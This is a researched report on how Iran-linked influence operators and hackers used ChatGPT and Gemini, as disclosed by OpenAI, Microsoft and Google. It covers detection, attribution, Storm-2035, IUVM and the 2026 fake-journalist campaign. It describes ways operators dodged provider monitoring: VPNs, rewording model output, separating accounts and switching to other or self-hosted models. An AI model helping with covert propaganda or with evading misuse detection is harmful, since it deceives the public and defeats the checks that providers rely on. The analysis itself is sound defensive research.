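# Iran-linked use of ChatGPT and Gemini, as reported by OpenAI, Microsoft and Google

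## How do AI companies detect Iran-linked use of their models, and what can their reports show?

OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are chatbots that use large language models to reply to a person's typed requests, called prompts. Since February 2024, both companies and OpenAI's partner Microsoft have published reports on people tied to Iran who used such models to write propaganda or prepare to break into computers. "Iran-linked" covers both users who probably work for a state body and users who operate from Iran for an employer nobody has named. Nearly all the public evidence comes from the companies, because only they can read what the users typed.

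In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the company argued that openness about misuse strengthens everyone's defenses, and that the habits of the most skilled attackers give early warning of what others may try later. Microsoft published its own account the same day and promised to keep the public informed. OpenAI described its exchange of information with other firms as part of a voluntary commitment, so the company has a good deal of freedom over what it publishes and when. The main reports are:

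- February 14, 2024: OpenAI and Microsoft, on five state-affiliated hacking groups, one of them Iranian.
- May 2024: OpenAI, on five influence operations, one of them Iranian, as Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) recounts.
- August 16, 2024: OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024), on Storm-2035, Microsoft's name for an operation that ran fake news sites aimed at US voters.
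- October 9, 2024: OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), with two Iranian hacking groups and more on Storm-2035.
- January 2025: Google, on hackers' use of Gemini, covered in Iran International's *Google says Iran-backed hackers use its Gemini AI for research*.
- February 2025: OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025).
- June 2025: OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), with a new case from Storm-2035.
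- November 5, 2025: Google, with Iran among four states whose hackers misused Gemini, according to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*.
- February 12, 2026: Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), an update to the November findings. GTIG is the Google Threat Intelligence Group, the team that tracks hackers and propagandists.
- May 11, 2026: the next *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* from Google (2026).
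- September 8, 2026: Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) with the subtitle *From Prompting to Autonomy*.
- October 8, 2026: OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, on one Russian and one Iranian influence operation.
- November 16, 2026: Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) with the subtitle *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*.

### Propagandists, hackers and their names

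An influence operation is an attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Its operators often work through personas, which are invented people with names and profiles. Government-backed hacking groups are teams that analysts believe break into computers for a state. Security firms also call them APTs, short for "advanced persistent threat." Much of their work is reconnaissance (gathering information about a target before an attack) and phishing (sending messages that trick people into giving up a password or opening a harmful file).

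Propaganda is easier for investigators to find than phishing emails or malware. It has to appear in public to work, so anyone who knows the wording can search for it. A phishing email goes to a few people, and malware may never leave its author's machine.

A hacking group usually has several names because each security firm sorts attacks into groups using its own evidence, then names the groups itself. Microsoft previously used the name CURIUM for Crimson Sandstorm, the Iranian group in the first joint disclosure. It writes that Crimson Sandstorm "overlaps with" the groups other researchers track as Tortoiseshell, Imperial Kitten and Yellow Liderc. This is a weaker claim than saying they are the same group, because two firms can agree about most of the attacks and disagree about the rest.

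### From a lead to a ban

In the Iranian cases of 2024, OpenAI's leads tended to come from outside the company. For the February report, Microsoft collected activity from infrastructure that its analysts already associated with hackers, then passed the information to OpenAI, which could look for misuse on its own service. Microsoft was tracking more than 300 groups at the time, 160 of them state actors. In its October report, OpenAI noted how each case had begun. It learned of both Iranian hacking groups through tips, and of Storm-2035 through public reporting. Its internal investigations found four other cases in that report, none of which it tied to Iran. The sample is small, but it suggests that OpenAI was finding Iranian users mainly after someone else had identified suspicious activity.

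Google has more sources of its own. It said its May 2026 findings drew on Gemini, GTIG's research and incident-response work by Mandiant, the Google unit that investigates break-ins for clients.

Once investigators have identified a suspect account, they can read its prompts and the model's replies and see how the user connects. A single prompt is rarely conclusive. For example, accounts that OpenAI associated with CyberAv3ngers, a group known for attacks on water systems, asked for the default password of an industrial router, but a maintenance engineer might well ask the same thing. OpenAI therefore gives more weight to patterns of behavior than to isolated exchanges, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025). Its staff also use AI to analyze the logs. OpenAI wrote that by October 2024 new tools had cut some analytical steps from days to minutes, though the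 work still needed human judgment throughout.

Investigators can use the logs to detect an attack before it happens. OpenAI most often caught people after they had acquired email addresses and social media accounts but before they released a finished post or program. One Iranian group, Storm-0817, asked ChatGPT for help with Android malware that was still in development, and the code exposed the web domain the group was using for tests.

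Investigators then try to match activity in the chatbot with evidence elsewhere. If the activity involves propaganda, they search for the text online. OpenAI traced Storm-2035's output to five websites and to accounts on X and Instagram. Investigators can also link hackers to chatbot accounts by comparing infrastructure. When a suspected China-based group sent phishing emails to OpenAI's staff, investigators found ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure as the campaign. Sometimes there is no match. Google reported in May 2026 that influence operators had sought help with articles and other material, but that its analysts had not found the results in circulation. In such cases, the company can see what users drafted but can't tell whether anyone published it.

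The company then closes the accounts. Google also uses classifiers, which are automatic filters for suspect requests, and protections built into the model. People whose accounts are banned can return, and by June 2025 OpenAI was listing Storm-2035 under "recidivist" activity.

The last step is to share the findings. In February 2024, Microsoft committed to notifying any AI provider whose service a tracked group was using, and to sharing data so that the provider could verify the finding independently. After the Storm-2035 ban, OpenAI shared information with government, election campaigns and industry. In its February 2025 report, OpenAI argued that such findings are most valuable when they also reach web hosts, software developers, social media companies and independent researchers.

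### Reaching the models from Iran

Neither ChatGPT nor Gemini was officially available in Iran as of 2025, according to the two companies' lists of supported countries. People there can still reach them through a VPN, which routes a connection through a computer elsewhere. The Iranian operators whom OpenAI banned in October 2026 used VPNs and typed mainly in Persian, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). Their VPN use is consistent with a block still being in place but doesn't prove it, since people who pose as foreign journalists have other reasons to hide their location.

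VPNs make attribution harder because investigators see the VPN's IP address instead of the user's. They have to rely on language, users' mistakes and links to accounts they already know. Many Iranians who only want to hide their location also send Persian prompts through a VPN. In May 2026, Google described how hackers in general also use middleware and automated sign-ups to get anonymous access to premium models.

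### Grades of attribution

Attribution is a judgment, made with more or less confidence, about who is behind an account or operation. In a hacking case it usually has two links, one from the account to a known group and one from the group to a state, and either can be weak. OpenAI relies on others for both links in the case of the group CyberAv3ngers. OpenAI's *CyberAv3ngers* (2024) says the accounts "appear to belong" to the group, based on the assessment of a "credible source" whom the company does not name. It says the group "has been publicly reported as affiliated" with the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces.

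The strongest terms tie a group to the Iranian state. OpenAI called Crimson Sandstorm "state-affiliated" in February 2024, while Microsoft assessed that it was connected to the IRGC. Google used "Iranian government-backed" in January 2025. "Iran-linked" is weaker because it doesn't specify the link. "Likely Iran-linked" is weaker still, since it means the company thinks an unspecified link probably exists.

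"Iran-based" and "Iran-origin" are claims about place. OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024) uses "Iran-origin". A company can be quite certain that an operation originated in Iran without knowing who employs the operators. In October 2026, OpenAI said that the accounts behind a set of fake journalists appeared to originate in Iran, but it named no person or organization as responsible. The labels therefore do not rank neatly by confidence, because a report can make a firm finding about location and none about the government. Companies also do not always use the labels strictly. OpenAI (2024) calls Storm-0817 both "Iran-linked" and "Iran-based" on the same page.

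Treating a country-of-origin label as evidence of state backing produces errors, including in the press. A Dark Reading headline in May 2024 called five operations "state-backed", but The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel* shows that STOIC, a commercial company in Israel, ran one of them. Counting an "Iran-origin" case as a state operation risks the same error, because the operators might be officials, contractors or volunteers.

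### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The lower categories depend on how many platforms an operation uses and whether its content spreads beyond the community where it started, and the upper ones depend on who amplifies that content.

| Category | What places an operation there |
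|---|---|
| 1 | It stays on one platform and in one community |
| 2 | It spreads to other communities on one platform, or posts on several platforms without spreading |
| 3 | It spreads among real users on several platforms, but mainstream media do not carry it |
| 4 | Mainstream media carry its message beyond social media |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It sets off a policy response or other concrete action, or it carries a call for violence |

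To assign a category, investigators count followers, likes and replies, and look for real people outside the network who engaged with it. In OpenAI's October 2024 report, a network that posted replies on X against the foundation of the late Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was rated Category 1 because most of its accounts had no followers and nobody answered. OpenAI put another network, with about 150 known accounts on X and Facebook, at the top of Category 2 because it drew occasional replies from real people. A Russian operation reached Category 3 after its fake news sites secured "information partnerships" with organizations including a school in Wales and a church in Yorkshire. Category 4 would have required coverage in the mainstream press. A hoax about a Russian troll, which spread widely on social media in June 2024, came close to that level.

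These ratings don't measure whether anyone changed their mind, and small differences at the bottom of the scale can mislead. Storm-2035 was rated a low Category 2 in August 2024, when it was posting on several platforms, and a Category 1 in the case that OpenAI (2025) describes, when it was posting on one. It had no meaningful audience either time. At the upper end of the scale, OpenAI gave its first Category 5 in October 2026, to the Russian operation in that month's report, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

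### Gaps in the evidence

An AI company can see only the activity on its own service. After OpenAI banned the 150-account network in June 2024, the accounts stopped posting for weeks, and some resumed in late August with posts that looked AI-written. The text had not come from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI did not say where it came from. Ynetnews reports that Google's analysts have since found attackers using Anthropic's Claude and China's DeepSeek-Coder as well as Gemini. It also reports that one Chinese group ran open models on its victims' own cloud computers, where it could avoid some of the monitoring that commercial providers do. If Iranian accounts disappear from ChatGPT, the operators may have given up or switched tools.

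Shares of use need even more care. Iranian groups "accounted for the largest Gemini use" among government-backed hackers, according to the Google report that Iran International quotes, but this can include only use that Google both detected and attributed. That tends to overstate the share of careless or well-studied groups, which are easier to identify. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Iranian hackers have 100 accounts and Russian hackers have 200, and that Google identifies 60% of the Iranian accounts and 10% of the Russian ones. Google would then count 60 Iranian accounts and 20 Russian ones, and would put Iran's share at 75% when it was actually a third.

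Outsiders also have to take the contents of the chats largely on trust. OpenAI's tables for the hacking groups paraphrase requests ("Asking why a bash code snippet returns an error") and omit the full exchange. Full prompts appear only rarely, and readers cannot tell how typical the chosen examples are.

Google and Microsoft also have a financial interest in these reports, because they sell security services and a frightening report is good advertising for them. Google's May 2026 report includes an invitation to request a demonstration, and Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a companion to the November report, presents the findings alongside the company's AI Threat Defense product. Microsoft mentioned its Copilot for Security in the first disclosure. OpenAI had some incentive to play down the threat, since it was judging how much harm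 its own product had done, and in 2024 it found that the models gave hackers only "limited, incremental" help. These interests don't make the findings false, but they are a reason to put more weight on details that outsiders can check.

Some reports include details that outsiders can check. In August 2024, OpenAI listed the five Storm-2035 domains, among them niothinker[.]com and savannahtime[.]com, and its October report gave the test domain and server paths of Storm-0817's malware. An outside researcher can use a domain name to look for archived pages, registration records and links to other sites. Reporters could also follow up the bylines of the fake journalists of 2026. Langmoen did so with one of them for the broadcaster RFE/RL, in *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media*. Another, "Michael Harrison," had already surfaced in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian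 campaign, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026).

Such checks can show that a site or persona existed and what appeared under its name. They can seldom confirm that ChatGPT wrote the text or that the user was in Iran. The best corroboration of the user's location comes from another company with its own account records. Meta provided this in 2024, when it confirmed that the Instagram account OpenAI had found belonged to an Iranian network Meta had previously removed.

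## What did Iran-linked influence operators do with ChatGPT and Gemini in 2024 and 2025?

Iran-linked operators mostly used the models to write, edit and translate material for outlets they already ran. OpenAI's first published case, in May 2024, was about the International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM), an Iranian entity that Reuters had exposed in 2018. People associated with IUVM used ChatGPT to write and proofread long articles in English and French, and to produce headlines and tags, the keywords that label a web page. They published the results on iuvmpress[.]co, IUVM's website at the time (the FBI had seized earlier ones in 2020). The articles attacked the United States and Israel and praised the Palestinians, Iran and the "Axis of Resistance," Iran's network of allied governments and armed groups.

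According to OpenAI's *IUVM* (2024), the operators typically generated an article the day before publishing it and its tags immediately before publication, probably with an automated script. One article went online with ChatGPT's reply to the operator among its tags, so apparently nobody had read the tags.

### Storm-2035 and the US election

OpenAI's best-documented Iranian case began with Microsoft's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024), published on August 9, three months before the vote. Most of its findings on Iran concerned IRGC-linked hackers and a group that impersonates activists, but it also described Storm-2035, a network of four websites posing as American news outlets. It named three of the sites. Nio Thinker was aimed at liberals and called Donald Trump a "raving mad litigiosaur." Savannah Time claimed to be a trusted conservative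 source in Savannah. EvenPolitics published about ten articles a week.

The network was older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Microsoft traced the wider campaign back to at least 2020 and counted more than a dozen sites, in French, Spanish, Arabic and English. Mandiant had reported on EvenPolitics during the 2022 midterms, and X had removed a set of fake accounts that promoted it. Microsoft concluded from the sites' source code and traces in the articles that, by 2024, the operators were probably using AI-based tools to rephrase text stolen from US publications. The rewording hid the theft and helped the pages rank in search results.

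OpenAI followed up on Microsoft's report and banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts within a week. Their users had generated articles, typically 700 to 900 words long, for five websites that posed as progressive or conservative outlets, including one headlined "Why Kamala Harris Picked Tim Walz as Her Running Mate." They also wrote short comments in English and Spanish for about a dozen accounts on X and one on Instagram. They produced some of these by asking ChatGPT to rewrite other social media users' comments, which is an easy way to borrow a real person's tone and defeats a simple search for copied text.

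The operators wrote mainly about the war in Gaza, Israel's presence at the Paris Olympics and the US presidential election. They wrote less often about Venezuela, the rights of Latinos in the United States, and Scottish independence. They also published filler about fashion and beauty between political posts, including posts on inner beauty in both languages under the hashtag #VitalCaplini. OpenAI thought the operators might have used the filler to make the accounts look authentic or to attract followers. Using its image classifier, OpenAI found that the pictures in these posts had not come from its services.

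Some of the X accounts posed as Trump supporters and others as Harris supporters. One attacked Harris's policies on immigration and climate change with the hashtag #DumpKamala, and another warned against Trump with #DumpTrump, so it is hard to infer which candidate the operators wanted to win. *Iranians are creating fake websites and impersonating activists to create chaos* (Swenson, 2024), an Associated Press article, noted that US intelligence officials believed at the time that Iran wanted to undermine candidates likely to increase tension with Tehran, a description that fits Trump. The ChatGPT posts fit better with a plan to inflame both sides. But OpenAI published only a few examples and no count for each candidate, so the operators could have favored one heavily.

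OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category 2 on the Breakout Scale. Most of the social media posts OpenAI found had few or no likes, shares or comments, and it found no sign of people sharing the articles there. Microsoft had not seen significant promotion of the sites either, though it thought this might start closer to election day.

OpenAI reported in its October 2024 case study that the operators had asked ChatGPT for tips on improving their social media engagement, which suggests they knew engagement was a problem. One user asked for an article arguing that Microsoft's exposure of the operation proved Iranian cyber operations had more impact than Russian or Chinese ones. OpenAI did not find the article online. The user may have intended it for a boss or a client, but that is a guess.

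The Instagram account posed as a supporter of Scottish independence. A Meta spokesperson told Axios that Meta had deactivated it and linked it to a 2021 Iranian campaign aimed at Scotland (*OpenAI deactivates ChatGPT accounts linked to Iranian disinformation operation*). Meta's *Recapping Our 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (2022) dates the original takedown of that campaign to December 2021, when the company removed eight Facebook accounts and 126 Instagram accounts. OpenAI's October report dates it to 2021 in one place and December 2022 in another. Microsoft knew about the websites and Meta knew about the Scottish campaign, but nobody had publicly connected them. OpenAI could connect them because the same actors were using ChatGPT to write for both.

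### Responses from Iran

Iran's mission to the United Nations responded to Microsoft's report before OpenAI made its announcement. In an emailed statement that Swenson quotes, it described Iran's cyber capabilities as defensive and called the US election "an internal matter in which Iran does not interfere." On August 19, three days after OpenAI's announcement, the mission also denied a report by US intelligence agencies that blamed Iran for hacking the Trump campaign, calling it "unsubstantiated," according to Iran International's *Iran denies US Intelligence report on Trump campaign hack* (2024). Neither statement directly answers the claims about ChatGPT.

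The Iranian technology site ITAnalyze objected that OpenAI had offered no proof that the users were Iranian, according to bne IntelliNews' *OpenAI claims it banned “Iranian influence operations” using its tech* (2024). A developer in Tehran whose project relied on OpenAI's models feared that the case would become another excuse to cut Iranians off. bne IntelliNews also complained that OpenAI had not released IP addresses, and said it could not find the posts on X.

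The complaint about proof is fair when applied to OpenAI's announcement alone, because the company asked readers to trust its reading of private logs. Meta's confirmation answers part of the complaint. The X accounts were no longer active when OpenAI published, which probably explains the missing posts. The outlet also wrote that the websites had come online only in May 2024, which seems to conflict with Mandiant's report on EvenPolitics two years earlier.

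### The operators return

In February 2025, OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) reported that the company had banned five more accounts. One had generated long articles for al-sarira[.]com, a site that outside researchers had tied to Storm-2035, and two had generated posts for the site's X account and two other X accounts. A fourth had generated a few Spanish articles for another site in the network. When Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria fell in December 2024, the operation generated text that praised Assad and denied that he was unpopular.

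The fifth account wrote in French for critiquepolitique[.]com, a Storm-2035 site, and in English for iuvmpress[.]co. Analysts had previously reported Storm-2035 and IUVM as separate operations. A connection between them could help identify who is behind Storm-2035, because the US Justice Department said when it seized IUVM's domains in 2020 that they were "used by or on behalf of" Iran's IRGC.

A shared writer doesn't prove shared management, though. OpenAI claimed only a potential relationship, "at least on the operator level." Some of the banned accounts spent more time on materials for teaching English and Spanish as foreign languages than on propaganda. In 2021, Meta linked the Scottish network to people in Iran, some of whom had a background in teaching English. The operators could be language teachers who write propaganda as a side job and might well work for two unrelated clients.

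Better evidence for an institutional link had appeared five months earlier. In *What's Hiding Under the Kilt?*, a study from Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, Linvill and Warren (2024) found that the three sites Microsoft had named shared an IP address with a fourth, notourwar[.]com. A shared address is weak evidence on its own, because hosting companies often put unrelated sites at one address, but these sites also ran the same version of WordPress with the same mix of plug-ins. In November 2023, notourwar[.]com published an apparently fabricated story about American officers at a naval base in Crete who exposed US help for Israeli operations in Gaza. Four days later, IUVM's site carried the story word for word. OpenAI's finding about the two websites it named was new, but it also supported a connection that outsiders had already started to trace.

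The operator of the fifth account also seems to have reworded ChatGPT's articles before publishing them. OpenAI noticed this by using its models to compare the meaning of the two versions, and suggested that the operator might have been trying to evade detection. If other operators do the same, investigators who search for exact wording will miss some of the published articles.

By June 2025, OpenAI had banned another set of accounts, which it said belonged to returning Storm-2035 operators. According to OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025), the users typed in Persian and asked for batches of comments in English or Spanish, usually a dozen at a time. They posted the comments on X through accounts that posed as residents of the United States, Britain, Ireland and Venezuela. Many of the profile pictures showed young women with their faces hidden behind phones, and some appear to have come from Pinterest.

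The operators wrote comments on Scottish independence and Irish reunification in English, and comments on Latino rights, Venezuela, Cuba and Iran's military strength in Spanish. Palestinian rights was the only subject they covered in both languages. OpenAI noticed that an account that usually posted in English about Scotland had posted in Spanish about Gaza, possibly because an operator had mixed up two accounts.

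OpenAI's case study called the operation "likely" linked to Iran, but the summary of the full report mentioned only "potential" links. Clemson researchers Murray and Linvill (2026) went further in *From Texas to Tehran*, tying at least 62 accounts to the IRGC. One group of accounts posted in Spanish and posed as people in the Americas, while another posted in English and posed as people in the British Isles. O'Connor (2026), in *Irish unity, Palestine and Soleimani*, an analysis for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, identifies this network as Storm-2035.

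O'Connor studied four of the accounts OpenAI cited, all posing as young people from Belfast. X's location feature indicated that they connected through a VPN in the Netherlands, using Android apps in Iran or "Western Asia." X warns that VPNs can make this feature inaccurate, but the location data is still a sign of Iranian origin from a source other than OpenAI.

### How long a ban holds

All four Belfast accounts were created on August 16, 2024, the day OpenAI announced its first ban on Storm-2035, so someone was evidently replacing the lost X accounts almost immediately. It is less clear when the operators regained access to ChatGPT. The text about Assad's fall shows that people working for the network were using it within four months of the ban, but OpenAI may have missed those people in August. The accounts in the June report were active by April 2025, since one of their posts mocked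 the tariffs Trump announced that month.

The accounts also kept posting after the June ban. On July 14, 2025, the four Belfast accounts published 50 posts, 45 of which followed a template with the same three hashtags and a statement condemning US sanctions against the International Criminal Court. They were still posting in February 2026, when O’Connor stopped collecting data. By March, X had suspended two of them and the other two had switched to posing as Scottish independence activists in Edinburgh. The operators may have opened new ChatGPT accounts, moved to another model or written the later posts themselves.

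A ban therefore seems to delay these operators by months at most, and it is unclear whether it delayed them even that long. Being banned may have changed how they worked. In 2024 they used the same cluster of accounts to write for websites, X and Instagram, which let OpenAI connect all three. They used the accounts banned in June 2025 to write only for X, and OpenAI thought they were making more effort to keep their projects apart. Separating projects makes it harder for investigators to trace the rest of the network from one exposed account.

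### Influence operators on Gemini

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, published on January 29, 2025, counted eight Iran-linked groups that used Gemini for influence operations, compared with three linked to China. The Iranian groups sent three quarters of all the prompts that Google attributed to influence operators. *America's Adversaries Use AI for Malign Influence, But Not to Great Effect* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, described this as three quarters of all "cases". But one busy group can send thousands of prompts, so the share of prompts doesn't measure the share of operations. It also covers only the users whom Google caught and identified.

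The tasks resembled those that OpenAI described, with more translation. Operators asked Gemini for:

- **Research:** overviews of current events, countries' policies toward the Middle East, and economic and political issues in Iran, the United States and Europe.
- **Drafting:** article titles, a report critical of Bahrain, text attacking a government minister, and an account of how a popular American TV show spreads harmful stereotypes.
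- **Translation:** news about the US economy put into Persian in a specified tone, and Persian proverbs put into other languages.
- **Tailoring:** English that sounded like a native speaker's, existing text on immigration and crime rewritten in a particular style, and a headline in French designed to get people to engage.

Google noted that Iranian operators habitually mix original and borrowed material. They would translate an existing article, then ask Gemini what particular phrases in it meant. This is a sensible way to get help with a foreign language, and a more modest use than generating propaganda. Some of the groups also asked for text that would rank well in search engines and for ways to increase engagement on social media.

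Google did not name the eight groups, so outsiders cannot tell whether Storm-2035 or IUVM was among them. It also did not match the Iranian prompts to published posts or estimate how many people saw the results. Its findings are therefore good evidence of what the operators wanted from the model, but provide very little evidence of what they achieved.

### Text without an audience

Ben Nimmo, the principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence team, has argued since the first of these cases that AI solves the wrong problem for propagandists. OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), which he wrote, argues roughly that a post needs a distribution system to reach anyone, such as an account with followers or a newspaper willing to quote it, and must then compete with everything real people are posting. On this account, a language model makes text cheaper to produce and more fluent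 but does not supply followers, so an operator can put in more effort without having more effect. Operators still face "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it," as Nimmo put it in Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations*.

OpenAI's own figures for the four Iranian cases fit this argument well.

| Case | Where the text appeared | Audience that OpenAI found | Breakout category |
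|---|---|---|---|
| IUVM, May 2024 | Own website, with branded accounts on three social networks | 10, 76 and 274 followers | 2 |
| Storm-2035, August 2024 | Five websites, X, Instagram | Few or no likes, shares or comments on most posts | Low 2 |
| IUVM and Storm-2035, February 2025 | Several websites, X | 157 followers for al-Sarira's X account, which followed 895 | Low 2 |
| Storm-2035, June 2025 | X | Typically 150–350 views, with no likes, shares or comments | 1 |

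Linvill and Warren objected to this way of measuring. They had found more than 80 X accounts, which they attributed to the IRGC, posing as British citizens and campaigning for Scottish independence and against Israel. Most of that network's posts also got little engagement, so OpenAI's description of Storm-2035 would have fitted it. Yet its roughly 250,000 posts received over 3.2 million likes, an average of about 13 each, and the most popular post had 82,000 likes and more than a million views. In early 2024 the network produced at least 4% of the posts on X about Scottish independence. A statement about "most posts" would miss the few that go viral, which can matter more than thousands that nobody reads.

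The objection to OpenAI's measure is right, but later evidence suggests that its conclusion about Storm-2035 was still correct. In June 2025, OpenAI looked for posts that real users had carried to larger audiences and found none. O'Connor provides an independent check on the best-performing posts as well as the typical ones. The four Belfast accounts published 5,405 posts in eighteen months, and the most successful post drew 137 replies, reposts and likes combined. To reach more people, the accounts replied to well-known accounts and attached popular hashtags, including one for a Turkish television drama that they used more than 2,000 times. This brought them thousands of interactions in total, some from journalists, political activists and public figures, but no significant following.

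The Scottish network is also consistent with Nimmo's argument. Linvill and Warren did not report that it used ChatGPT, and it succeeded because it had distribution. It had nearly 250,000 followers, built up since late 2021 with attractive stolen profile photos, shared hashtags and images with requests to repost them. But it also shows that Iranian operators can get distribution, so the failures in OpenAI's reports are a poor guide to what would happen if a network with an established audience started using a model to write its text. Nimmo warned against complacency in May 2024 because operations that fail for years can suddenly gain an audience when nobody is watching. The Scottish network had been running for more than two years before anyone publicly identified it.

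## How did Iran-linked influence operators use AI in 2026?

The best-documented case of 2026 is an operation OpenAI disclosed on October 8 and named "Bogus Bylines." Its operators invented seven journalists and offered long articles under their names to small and medium-sized online outlets around the world. OpenAI found almost 100 articles that about a dozen outlets had published or republished.

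Storm-2035 had published its articles on its own websites, where it didn't need anyone's approval but had few readers. Nimmo thought propagandists lacked distribution, which an established publication can provide if its editors accept the article.

### Where ChatGPT came in

The operators typed their prompts in Persian and produced text in Persian and English. According to Antoniuk and Iran Journal, they used ChatGPT to:

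- check and revise long articles
- write the pitches that went to editors
- produce batches of social media comments
- prepare figures and text for internal reports on the operation's results

The articles apparently existed in some form before ChatGPT revised them. The operators may have drafted them by hand, translated them or used another company's model. They also had to set up the journalists' accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X and other networks, and find outlets that would publish the articles.

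It is less clear whether ChatGPT helped invent the journalists. Langmoen reports that it did, as does Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, but Antoniuk does not list this among the tasks.

The operation published slowly. The articles OpenAI found appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, at a rate of six or seven a month, or about one for each invented journalist. EvenPolitics, one of Storm-2035's sites, had published about ten a week. A single competent writer could have produced everything in Bogus Bylines without AI. The operators were probably limited by how many editors would publish them, so generating more text would not have helped much.

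### From a profile to a newspaper column

One of the seven was "Ervin B. Hoskins," whose biography called him "an American freelance writer." He had accounts on several platforms, including X and Instagram. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times, reports that X's transparency information showed that his account connected through a "West Asia android app," and Instagram's showed that his account was based in Iran.

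AFP took these details from screenshots that OpenAI provided, and both accounts appeared to be suspended by then, so outsiders can't easily repeat the check. The labels are still fairly good evidence, because someone posing as an American has no reason to fake a location in Iran, and a VPN would normally hide a real one.

A small Florida newspaper published an opinion column under Hoskins's name that warned Americans about the consequences of the war with Iran. Mina (2026) recounts in *Iran's Borrowed Faces* that similar articles appeared under his name at Daily Kos, a progressive American site, and the British-based Middle East Monitor. Each article would have made the next pitch more convincing, because an editor who searched for Hoskins would have found his earlier articles.

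The Florida column was an opinion piece with an argument that a real American could have made. The clearest deception was about who was making it. Such an article is hard to catch because a fact-checker could confirm every statement in it and still miss that deception. Some coverage nevertheless describes the articles as hoaxes. The Jerusalem Post uses that word in its headline, *OpenAI: Iran made fake journalists to send global media anti-US, Israel hoaxes*, and RFE/RL's headline refers to "fake stories."

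### How the war shaped the themes

Bogus Bylines was running before the US-Iran war of 2026. Its articles became more frequent once the fighting began, according to The Straits Times. The operators may have been working harder, or editors may have wanted more commentary on Iran.

The campaign was mainly about the war and, to a lesser degree, American politics, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The social media comments portrayed the US as the aggressor and Iran as its victim holding out under pressure, and suggested that Israel was an unreliable ally, according to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026).

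### Who ran it

OpenAI was fairly confident about where the activity came from. It thought the activity looked like the work of "a commercial actor running a for-hire influence campaign," but it could not identify the company and made no finding about the client.

This leaves the Iranian state's role unclear. A ministry or the IRGC could have hired a firm to keep its own name out of the campaign, but a political faction or a private backer could also have paid for it. The firm could also be a front for a state body. The themes would suit either the government or a private client who supports it. The Straits Times presents the case as an example of what "state actors" can do with AI, which goes further than OpenAI's finding.

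The internal reports suggest that the operators had to account for their work to somebody, which would fit either a firm with a paying client or a government office. The Russian operators OpenAI exposed on the same day also used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR, and OpenAI did not describe them as a business.

In March 2026, the month in which the name "Michael Harrison" was first noticed, Meta announced that it had removed an Iran-linked network of 294 Instagram accounts, eight Facebook accounts and two Facebook pages. PolitiFact reports that the network's personas included an American political scientist, a women's rights activist and an Albanian cartoonist. If the same people ran this network and Bogus Bylines, Meta's records could help to identify them, but one shared name, and a common one, is weak evidence that they did. OpenAI passed information about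 Bogus Bylines to the authorities, who may be able to trace payments that an AI company cannot see.

### Planted articles and mass comments

The operators also posted comments in English and Persian, often only minutes apart. Iran Journal describes more than two dozen batches of hostile Persian replies to posts by Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster in Britain that criticizes Iran's government. Most of the comments got a few likes at best, and many of those likes came from the operation's own accounts.

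The internal reports greatly overstated how many people saw the operators' comments. They counted views of the posts the operators had commented under, not views of the comments themselves, which OpenAI called misleading. To use invented numbers, if a broadcaster's post had 500,000 views but only 40 people saw the operation's reply, the report would record 500,000 views. The reports' recipients may have believed that the commenting was working, which could explain why it continued.

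OpenAI placed the comments in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale and the articles in Category 4. None of the four Iranian cases it reported in 2024 and 2025 was rated above Category 2. Johnson partly attributes the high ratings of the Iranian and Russian operations to the fact-checks and official denials they provoked, but all of the article's examples come from the Russian operation. The Iranian articles seem to have got their rating because real publications carried them.

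A campaign can be rated Category 4 without reaching many readers. Some of the outlets shared the articles on their own social media pages, and one had nearly two million Facebook followers in August 2026, a much larger potential audience than Storm-2035 ever had. But most followers of a page don't see any particular post, and Johnson reports that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. According to NPR, OpenAI judged that placing stories in established outlets seemed to reach more people than using fake social media accounts. That is probably true here, given how little attention the fake accounts' comments got, but nobody has published readership figures for the articles.

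### Did AI make the articles publishable?

Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher who co-wrote the study of Iran's Scottish network, told NPR that AI was valuable to the operators "above and beyond just being a shortcut," because it helped them write English that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought an Iranian operation like this would have struggled much more a few years earlier.

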